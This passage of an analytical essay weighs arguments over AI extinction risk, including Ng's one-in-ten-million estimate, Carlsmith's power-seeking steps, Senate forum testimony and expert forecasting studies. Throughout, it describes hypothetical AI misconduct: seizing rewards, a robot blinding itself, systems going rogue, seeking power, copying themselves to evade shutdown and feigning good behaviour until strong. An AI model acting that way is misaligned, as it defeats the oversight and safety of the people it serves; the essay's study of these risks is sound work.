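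Alexander answered that nobody was proposing to write safety software for the machines of 2075. The first job was to find problems that would affect many kinds of machine, whatever their design, and he gave three examples:

- **Seizing the reward.** A system that learns by seeking a reward may find a way to take the reward without doing the work. People with an electrode in the right part of the brain will press a button to stimulate it thousands of times an hour and neglect everything else.
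- **Taking instructions literally.** A machine may do what someone said instead of what they meant. Told to bring peace to the world, it might decide that the surest way is to leave nobody alive.
- **Chasing huge promises.** A system that multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability is easy to exploit. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize worth a quadrillion points counts as 1,000 points, so the system prefers it to a certain 100.

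Alexander also gave reasons not to leave these problems to later researchers, who will know more about AI. Some faults may appear only in machines too powerful to stop, so experience with weaker ones could mislead people. Researchers also often underestimate how long a problem will take. He wrote that leading scientists at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language.

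Alexander's list answers Ng better than the alien message does because it describes research Ng could have joined in 2015. But finding a problem is much easier than solving it, and no one could tell from the list which problems would still matter in the machines people actually built.

### Why early research may miss its target

The best defense of Ng comes from Ord, who himself wanted people to start early. Ord argued that we are "nearsighted with respect to time", meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may later find that another danger was more serious, that they studied the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have solved it anyway. Better tools might also have made the same work easy later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done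 in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

But he thought other kinds of work might be worth ten times as much if done early. An hour spent recruiting people to a cause could lead to a hundred hours of later work. Finding out that everyone is heading in the wrong direction is also more useful at the start. And some research has to happen in stages, with each finished before the next can begin.

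Ord agreed with much of what Ng said about research but did not accept that everyone should wait. Someone who does not know how to work on a problem productively can still train people, raise money or help find out what productive work would look like.

### Which early work proved useful

Language models arrived a few years later and provided a test. The most abstract research has produced the least. Starting in 2013, MIRI, the non-profit that had published replies to Brooks, concentrated on the theory of how an ideal reasoning machine should behave. In 2017 it moved to a new program with more engineering, and in December 2020 it announced that this program had "largely failed". By 2023 it had made policy and public communication its priorities.

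This fits Ord's warning about specific research, although MIRI did not blame language models and reached its conclusion two years before ChatGPT. It does not support the idea that the danger is remote. MIRI thinks researchers are very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction, and it wants an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people.

Research on the learning systems of the day did better. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper on practical safety problems in machine learning. One was a version of Alexander's seized reward, in which a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess might shut off its own vision. The blog post *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, named after the paper, calls it a cornerstone of the field and credits it with influencing how companies make powerful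 models safer. Some of this work came from Google Brain, which Ng had founded and since left, about a year after he said he did not know how to do such work.

The most widely used result is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a system's answers, and the system learns to produce answers that it predicts they will rank highly, so nobody has to write down exactly what they want. TIME's profile of Paul Christiano, one of the method's main architects, says that alignment researchers therefore no longer worry about having to spell out every goal. Much of the problem Alexander raised about literal instructions has gone away, but more of the one he raised about seized rewards remains, because people can still rank flattering answers highly.

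Human feedback looks like a success for early work, since Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. But others might have developed it anyway. A comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that the team behind ChatGPT would "pretty obviously" have done the same thing or something equally good. If so, starting early saved less time than it seems.

Early warnings may even have done some harm. Language models learn from text that includes discussions of AI, so they may pick up the idea that AI systems misbehave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by training models on different mixtures of text. Adding more text that showed AI behaving well cut the rate of misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%, and this remedy is fairly easy to apply. People who wrote about hostile machines in 2015 could hardly have foreseen that language models would be trained on their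 essays. The result does not show how much of the harm comes from such essays and how much from science fiction.

Ng was therefore right that much early research would miss its target, but wrong about how long it would take for useful work to become possible, which was about two years. That work may not be enough, because human feedback depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, and that gets harder as systems become more capable than the people judging them.

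### What a late start costs

A made-up example shows how much an early start could reduce the risk if early work is useful. Suppose that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 10 to 100 years from now, and that people need 20 years of work to learn to control it. If they start now, they will be ready in year 20 and will be late only if the AI arrives between years 10 and 20, an 11% chance (10 of the 90 possible years). If they start in 20 years, they will be ready in year 40, and the chance of being late will be 33% (30 of the 90 years).

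Ng would object that work done now achieves little. The table allows for this by giving a lower value to each year of work in the first 20 years and counting later work in full.

| Plan | Value of early work, compared with later work | Ready in year | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | The same | 20 | 11% |
| Start now | Half | 30 | 22% |
| Start now | A tenth | 38 | 31% |
| Start in 20 years | No early work | 40 | 33% |

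If early work is worth only a tenth as much, 20 years of it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. That reduction might still be worthwhile when the danger is extinction, but Ng could reasonably ask whether the same people would do more good working on other problems. If early work is worth half as much, the case for starting now is far stronger.

A reliable early warning would help Ng's case more than anything else. Suppose a clear sign always appeared 20 years before dangerous AI. Until people saw it, they would know they had at least 20 years, so they could do other things and be no more likely to be late than if they had started now.

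However, the warning has to be early enough and dependable. If it comes only 10 years ahead, everyone who waits for it will be 10 years late. If a 20-year warning fails to appear in one case out of ten, waiting for it raises the chance of being late from 11% to 20%.

Expert forecasts, an obvious candidate for such a warning, have changed too quickly to give much notice. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) reports that the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. Someone who planned to start preparing when the forecast dropped to 20 years would soon have seen it drop to 5.

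Ord does not expect the uncertainty to resolve until the change is already happening. He gives an 80% chance that AI able to transform the world, or take it over if its aims were wrong, will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. He uses this range to judge real projects, such as writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that such AI will arrive before then, making the book too late, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. Ord therefore thinks a long wait is possible but not safe to assume. He compares officials who pick the date they like best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

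### What people mean by "premature"

People who call the fear premature may mean that the danger is too far away, that nobody knows how to work on it, that the evidence is too weak to act on, or that other problems should come first. Each of these claims would stop being true for a different reason.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed experts about superintelligence and treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* asks in reply whether people should ignore a catastrophic risk simply because most experts think it is more than 25 years away. Under Etzioni's rule, people would always start too late on a problem that takes 40 years to solve.

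Shorter forecasts have since made this sense hard to maintain. *Broad Timelines* cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who pointed out that before ChatGPT, people with "long" timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years and so thought it premature to work on controlling it. People with "short" timelines expected it in 10 to 20 years and wanted to start at once. Many of those who still have long timelines now say 10 to 20 years, the same range that used to count as a reason to start.

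Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, took a middle position. According to a comment in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he agreed that important issues would arise when human-level AI was near, but thought that until then people should discuss them without acting. His approach depends on someone noticing when human-level AI is near.

Ng mostly meant that nobody could work productively on the problem. That can change long before the danger arrives, as soon as somebody finds a useful method.

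### Whether the fear crowds out concern about jobs

Ng also thought that other problems should come first, above all the loss of jobs. In 2015 he expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers. A year later, according to Higginbotham, he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested that governments could pay people to study. He wrote on Quora that fear of killer AI was already making leaders "misallocate resources to address a phantom". According to Lynch, he also complained that the hype was helping to whitewash the damage to jobs.

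Very little money was being spent on AI risk at the time. Alexander observed in 2015 that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned about ten times as much from one fight as anyone had ever spent on AI risk. The criticism is fairer when applied to politicians' attention, which did shift later. According to MIRI, whose chief executive attended, the US Senate majority leader opened a 2023 Senate forum on AI risk by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

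Among the public, the fear does not seem to push other worries aside. In a study published in April 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research program. Participants read different accounts of the risks of AI, and those who read dramatic warnings remained just as alert to present-day problems. This is good evidence about what ordinary people care about, but Ng's complaint was about leaders, and a legislature that spends time on extinction has less time for unemployment.

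## Ng's estimate of a one in ten million chance of extinction

In 2015 Ng guessed that the danger was centuries away. Eight years later, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he put the chance that AI would take over and wipe out humanity in the next 100 years at one in ten million. On 6 December 2023 four US senators, led by the majority leader Chuck Schumer, held the forum, which was on AI risk and had fifteen guests. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists among the guests Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI.

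In a letter to his newsletter's readers, *Existential risk I don't get it*, Ng promised to keep an open mind and speak with some of those who thought AI might cause extinction. After those conversations, he told the senators that he still saw no plausible way for it to happen.

### The three steps

Ng thought that averaging people's opinions was a poor way to assess the danger. He proposed a Fermi estimate instead, a rough calculation that splits a hard question into parts that are easier to guess. He listed three steps that would lead to extinction and guessed the chance of each:

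1. A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. It might, for example, decide that this is the best way to cut carbon emissions. Ng put the chance below 0.1%, because the systems of the day already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm.
2. Other leading systems fail to spot the rogue one and stop it or raise the alarm. Ng put this below 1%, because companies, universities and society in general were getting better at identifying risks from AI.
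3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps by getting hold of nuclear weapons or manipulating people into using them. Ng put this below 1% too. Killing every last person would probably mean making the Earth unfit for human life, and safeguards surround the tools that could do that.

Multiplying 0.1% by 1% and 1% again gives 0.00001%, or one in ten million. If the risk stayed the same in every century, AI would cause extinction about once in a billion years on average.

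Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. He meant it to illustrate a method and thought a more rigorous study would give a more accurate figure, so it would be unfair to treat one in ten million as a measurement. But he wrote that he believed the risk was "vanishingly small" regardless.

Ng had some evidence for the first step. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, a letter he published a week after the forum, he described trying to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave the model a command that would supposedly start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and added that humans were the biggest cause of those emissions. He tried many wordings, but GPT-4 never used the command and instead chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

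This is good evidence against an old version of the fear, in which a machine takes an order so literally that it kills people to carry it out. Thorstad got a similar result with a later model, GPT-4o. He asked it Russell's example, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds.

The tests are much weaker evidence for a figure as low as 0.1%. If a system passes a test *n* times without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 passes in a row. Ng's first step also covers every leading system of the next 100 years. If developers released 50 such systems and each had an independent 0.1% chance of going rogue, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%.

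### How one step changes the next

Ng's multiplication works only if each number is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. Let R mean that a system goes rogue, U that nobody stops it, and M that it gains the means to kill everyone. The chance of all three is then:

P(R) × P(U given R) × P(M given R and U)

The second number is therefore the chance that other systems would fail in a world where a leading system has already gone rogue. In that world, something has gone badly wrong with the way people build AI. Developers train the other systems by similar methods and on much of the same text, so those systems may have the same flaw and be less reliable at protecting people.

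Suppose the other systems fail to stop a rogue one 1% of the time if its flaw is unique, as Ng guessed, but 50% of the time if they share the flaw. If half of all rogue systems have a shared flaw, the second number becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50%, or 25.5%, which makes the final estimate about 25 times higher. The third number would probably rise too, since a system that had evaded all the others would be unusually capable and would have had time to look for weapons.

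Using AI systems to guard against each other still has merit. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) proposed several publicly funded laboratories in different democracies, so that if one lost control of its AI, the others could help defend people. But Bengio thought researchers would first have to solve alignment, while Ng assumed existing trends would provide good enough guards. In 2026, AI models broke into outside computer systems during tests, which gives some evidence about Ng's first two steps.

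### Routes that Ng left out

Ng estimated the chance of extinction through a single chain of events, but the total risk also includes every other route to extinction. He acknowledged one gap, that the AI responsible might not be one of the leading systems.

Bengio described a route to catastrophe that does not require any system to go rogue. AI becomes faster and cheaper than people, so organizations let it make more of their decisions to keep up with competitors that do the same. Checking those decisions costs money, so human oversight shrinks and people gradually hand over control. If this had even a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction within the century, it would be 10,000 times as likely to do so as Ng's chain. It might also leave people alive but permanently without power, an existential catastrophe that Ng's estimate does not include.

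Someone might also give an AI a dangerous goal on purpose. Bengio noted that some AI researchers have publicly said they want more capable machines to replace humanity. If such a person told a powerful system to put its own survival first, the system's ability to understand instructions would not protect people.

Ng considered deliberate misuse separately, and thought the use of AI to make biological weapons deserved more study than any other doomsday risk. He doubted that AI would help much, because planning an attack is only part of the work. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part takes. If AI did 10% of the work instantly, the other 90% would remain. This argument depends on AI continuing to help with only a small part of the work. Ng also expected an early warning, because drug companies would be able to produce many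 new cures cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist group could design a weapon.

### What other numbers give

Errors in the three numbers also multiply, so if each number is ten times too low, the result is 1,000 times too low. The table shows the result for different figures.

| Assumptions | Goes rogue | Nobody stops it | Gains the means | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's figures | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000,000 |
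| Half of rogue systems have a shared flaw | 0.1% | 25.5% | 1% | About 1 in 390,000 |
| Each of Ng's figures is ten times too low | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Higher figures throughout | 10% | 30% | 10% | About 1 in 330 (0.3%) |

The figures in the last row are invented but not wildly pessimistic. Someone who accepted them would still think that AI will probably never go rogue, that other systems would probably stop it if it did, and that it would probably lack the means to kill everyone. Yet they give a 0.3% chance of extinction, which is 30,000 times Ng's estimate. With about 8 billion people alive, Ng's estimate is equivalent to an average of 800 deaths in a century, while a 0.3% chance is equivalent to 24 million.

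Very low estimates have a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. A calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if its own reasoning is sound. To find the overall chance, one also has to allow for a mistake:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is badly wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility that the report is wrong.

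Suppose there is only a 1% chance that Ng's argument is flawed, and only a 0.1% chance of extinction if it is. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, a hundred times his figure. A flaw could also mean the danger is smaller than Ng thought, but an estimate already close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. For the same reason, anyone nearly certain that AI will kill everyone should be less sure.

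### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had used the same method in 2021 and got a result about half a million times higher. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* considers AI systems that can make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best people at some task that brings power, such as science or persuasion. It estimates the chance of each of six steps happening by 2070, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

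| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

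Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%, but in May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. In a 2025 post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic were building had a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He was about to join Anthropic to help shape the character of its AI.

Ng's first step roughly matches Carlsmith's first four, and Ng's last two roughly match Carlsmith's last two, so we can compare them to see where the gap between their estimates comes from.

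| Part of the argument | Ng | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful AI turns against people | 0.1% | 13.5% | 135 |
| People fail to stop it and the result is existential | 0.01% | 38% | 3,800 |
| Whole argument | 0.00001% | 5.1% | About 510,000 |

Ng and Carlsmith differ more on what happens after an AI has gone wrong, partly because Ng's estimate covers only outcomes in which everyone dies, while Carlsmith's covers any in which people permanently lose power. An AI might take power mainly by peaceful means, such as providing valuable services.

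The rest is a disagreement about control. Carlsmith expected people to fight back. He thought early failures might lead to product recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans, and he pointed out that nuclear accidents had made some countries build fewer reactors. But he doubted this would always be enough. AI might improve too quickly, careful developers might lose out to careless ones, and a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to misbehave.

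Carlsmith's figures are loose, as he said. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His 65% for the first step now looks too low, given how far AI has come. If the first two steps were certain and we kept his estimates for the other four, the overall probability would be about 10%.

Thorstad disputes the third and fourth steps. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that an AI would have to care remarkably little about people to disempower all of them for its other goals, and that nobody has shown it would care so little. If he is right, the 40% and 65% are much too high. Lowering both to 5% would reduce the total to about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is still about 5,000 times Ng's estimate.

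### Whether multiplying steps misleads people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that estimates of this type tend to be too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%.

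Yudkowsky gives three reasons for such errors. When people estimate the chance of a later step, they do not revise their views enough to reflect the earlier, surprising steps having happened. They treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it. They also avoid numbers close to 100%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more steps. If someone gives each of ten steps an 80% chance, the chance of all ten happening comes out at 11%, but it should have been 60% if the right figure for each step was 95%.

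The first two reasons apply to Ng, who may have underrated shared flaws and left out other routes. The third doesn't, since his result is low mainly because his individual figures are low. It is a fairer criticism of Carlsmith, who used six steps with mostly moderate figures. Carlsmith knew of the problem and reworked his argument into three steps, which again gave about 5%. This was a weak check, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also regarded his result as a lower bound, since AI could seize power without all six steps being true.

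Yudkowsky had criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate on another subject. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. He has a point, because the multiplication is correct and the mistakes Yudkowsky describes are all in the choice of steps and numbers.

Ng worried about a bias in the opposite direction. He quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that when people are asked about the chance of a tsunami hitting California, they picture tsunamis and so tend to overestimate the chance. Ng thought that even some AI scientists overrate the risk of catastrophe for the same reason. Carlsmith had similar doubts about his own work. His scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he knew that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

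Research on judgment supports both complaints. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that people sometimes rate a combination of events as more likely than one of the events alone, although it can't be. They also sometimes rate the chance that at least one of two events will happen as lower than the chance of one of them. A detailed story about AI taking over may therefore sound more likely than it is, while the combined risk from many different routes may seem lower than it is.

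Listing every route does not automatically fix this. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite of Yudkowsky's fallacy. If someone lists 20 independent routes to disaster and gives each a 1% chance, the total is about 18%. If the true chance of each is 0.1%, the total should be only about 2%.

These biases are a reason to distrust precise figures on either side, but they can't be used to work out the correct one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that people mean different things by "doom". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton thought a 10% risk of extinction (a million times Ng's figure) was "a not unreasonable estimate".

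### What other witnesses told the forum

Russell, Bengio and Bourgon gave no probabilities in their written statements, but all three took the danger far more seriously than Ng did. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) warned that building AGI without knowing how to control it could lead to human extinction. He wrote that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought AGI was much closer than they had believed. He considered it far better to prepare too early than too late.

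Bengio called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He conceded that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers researchers have not yet reproduced in a laboratory.

The strongest warning came from Bourgon (2023), who wrote in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that extinction would be the most likely outcome if people built AI smarter than themselves before solving alignment. He did not think the AI systems of 2023 posed an existential threat. He based his prediction on the claim that less intelligent beings have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and he assumed that researchers would make little progress on alignment first.

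Like Ng, Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at a technology think tank, was skeptical. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Omaar said it was misleading to claim that AI developers are playing God.

### Who has to prove what

Ng complained that most arguments for extinction come down to "it could happen", and that nobody can prove a negative. He wrote that he could not prove AI won't kill everyone, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. He also accused some of the people spreading the fear of gaining money or attention from it.

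Ng is right that nobody can prove a complex technology will never cause a disaster. If the possibility of disaster were enough to shift the burden of proof, people could not build anything new. But the other witnesses also described how AI might acquire harmful goals and why people might fail to stop it. By contrast, there is no evidence that the aliens in Ng's comparison exist or are listening.

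Bengio wanted developers of potentially dangerous AI to provide scientific evidence that it would be safe enough, as drug companies must for a new medicine. He did not ask for proof that disaster was impossible. Russell also wanted developers to demonstrate safety to regulators before releasing a system. He admitted that "safe" was too vague to be a requirement, so he proposed starting by ruling out specific behaviors, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers.

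Bourgon set a higher standard. He wanted countries to agree not to build AI smarter than people until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe. The later Statement on Superintelligence, quoted in a comment on Carlsmith's 2025 post, called for a ban until there was both such a consensus and strong public support. Under either rule, lasting disagreement among experts would be enough to stop development.

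The comparison with medicines has a weakness, because a drug trial can reveal a side effect by harming a few volunteers, but nobody can run a trial to see whether an AI causes extinction. Developers could test a system for dangerous abilities and observe how it behaves when it has a chance to escape control, but they would still have to judge how far those results apply to more powerful systems.

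Ng accepted that companies should have to make products such as medical devices and self-driving cars safe, but he did not want similar rules for AI models, which he compared to electric motors. A motor can power a blender or a weapon, so in his view it makes sense to regulate the weapon rather than the motor. The comparison is less convincing for an agent that can take actions its makers did not choose than for AI that does nothing until someone builds it into a product.

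Waiting for evidence can also do harm. Ng argued that AI could help with pandemics and climate change, and that any estimate of its dangers should include the risks it reduces. Suppose a year's delay would lead to a million deaths because new treatments would arrive later. In a population of 8 billion, that equals the expected deaths from a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction. If the total risk from AI is one in ten million, the delay would cause more expected deaths than it could prevent. If the risk is 0.3%, the delay would prevent more than it caused if it removed more than about a twenty-fourth of that risk.

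This calculation counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. A government that delays AI for too long can change its mind, although it cannot bring back those who died in the meantime. This difference is a good reason to make developers provide evidence of safety before they build something that might be impossible to control, but it does not justify demanding certainty, which they could never provide.

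Ng also wanted better evidence, but he wanted public agencies to gather it. He asked Congress to fund bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to list possible disasters and estimate the chance of each. Bengio thought it would be a mistake to leave the government to find the faults in the most dangerous systems. He argued that companies would have a strong reason to pay for safety research themselves if they had to show that their systems were safe.

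## Studies of why experts disagree about AI risk

Ng's estimate of the risk of extinction is about half a million times lower than Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, and they made their estimates separately. Other researchers have studied groups of people who disagree almost as widely, to find out whether the two sides misunderstand each other or expect different things.

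The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. It recruited specialists and "superforecasters", people whose forecasts had been very accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on world politics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and needed more than a few months to absorb them. The institute tested this with a smaller, more intensive project.

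### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together eleven people who were skeptical of AI risk and eleven who were concerned about it. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

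The skeptics began by reading the case for concern. Both groups then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which billions of people survive but are permanently disempowered, which Carlsmith's estimate includes.

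| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Estimates changed only slightly, and the debate caused little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

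Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of the gap. At the end of the study, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had said for itself. A few participants still felt misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

The groups started from different assumptions about what normally happens. Skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, which is also how Ng reasoned. The concerned participants pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, and they thought people would survive only if many things went right.

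An estimate of extinction risk can depend on whether extinction or survival is broken into a chain of required steps. Suppose extinction requires five steps, each with an 80% chance. The chance of extinction is then 0.8⁵, or 33%. If survival requires five such steps instead, the chance of survival is 33% and the chance of extinction is 67%. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which outcome should be broken into steps.

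The institute picked these 22 people because they disagreed, so the project can't be used to estimate how common each view is. Most of the skeptics were generalists, while all the concerned participants counted as specialists, so the gap between the groups may partly reflect how the two professions think.

### Which discoveries would change their minds

The participants and the institute's staff thought of about 250 questions that might help settle the dispute by 2030, and the participants made forecasts on the best 33. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the value of each question by how much each possible answer would change a person's estimate, weighted by how likely that answer was.

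In one example, someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. Their estimate of the risk will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Asking whether it will happen is useful because both answers are fairly likely and both would change the estimate. By contrast, the median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, but saw only about a 0.2% chance of that by 2030.

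The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would learn most if the median superforecaster raised their estimate of extinction risk to 5% or more. The concerned participants would learn most if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates, but this would not change the median skeptic's estimate at all.

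The skeptics' next question was about progress toward technology that could kill everyone. The concerned participants' next two were about war between major powers and about whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. METR checks AI models for dangerous abilities.

The question about METR's tests narrowed the disagreement more than any other, but only slightly. For one typical pair of a concerned person and a skeptic, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Most of that reduction comes from the possibility that testers don't find the abilities they were looking for and the concerned person's estimate falls slightly. If testers did find them, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

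These answers are a better guide to what people care about than to what they will do. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the risk of catastrophe would be 37% if the two deadly events happened. After about an hour's thought on a similar question, the median was 17%. Concerned participants also often said new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates that spring because of political attention to AI.

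### How much of the dispute is about timing

Both groups saw about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant work. But when the institute asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen.

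The skeptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Some important tasks might stay hard to automate for decades, as parts of driving have. Robots might lag far behind software, as Brooks expects. People might also decide against using powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive.

The participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

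| When one of these outcomes happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns need not add up to 100%. Over the whole period, the skeptics put the chance of a bad outcome at 30% and the concerned participants at 40%. They disagreed mostly about when it would happen.

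But the question covered milder disasters as well as a longer period. The concerned group's final estimate for existential catastrophe before 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. When milder disasters were included, it was less than five times as high for the period before 2100 and 1.3 times as high over a thousand years. Judged by these ratios, the milder disasters account for more of the agreement than the extra nine centuries do, but the longer period matters more in percentage points, because it shrinks the gap from 27 points to 10.

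The groups remained far apart on extinction. The median concerned participant saw a 12% chance that AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by 2100, compared with 0.02% for the median skeptic. So timing explains a good deal of the dispute about whether AI will do severe harm, but much less of the dispute about whether it will soon kill everyone.

The skeptics were also far more worried than Ng. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

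### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on AI or studied it at graduate level. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
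|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

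The answers formed two clusters. People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field called this cluster the view of AI as a controllable tool. The last two statements formed the second cluster, a view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. These views closely resemble Brooks's and Hawking's assumptions about control.

The groups differed most about the off switch and whether people overstate the risks, and much less about whether AI would try to preserve itself. Many respondents apparently expected such drives to emerge but thought people could deal with them.

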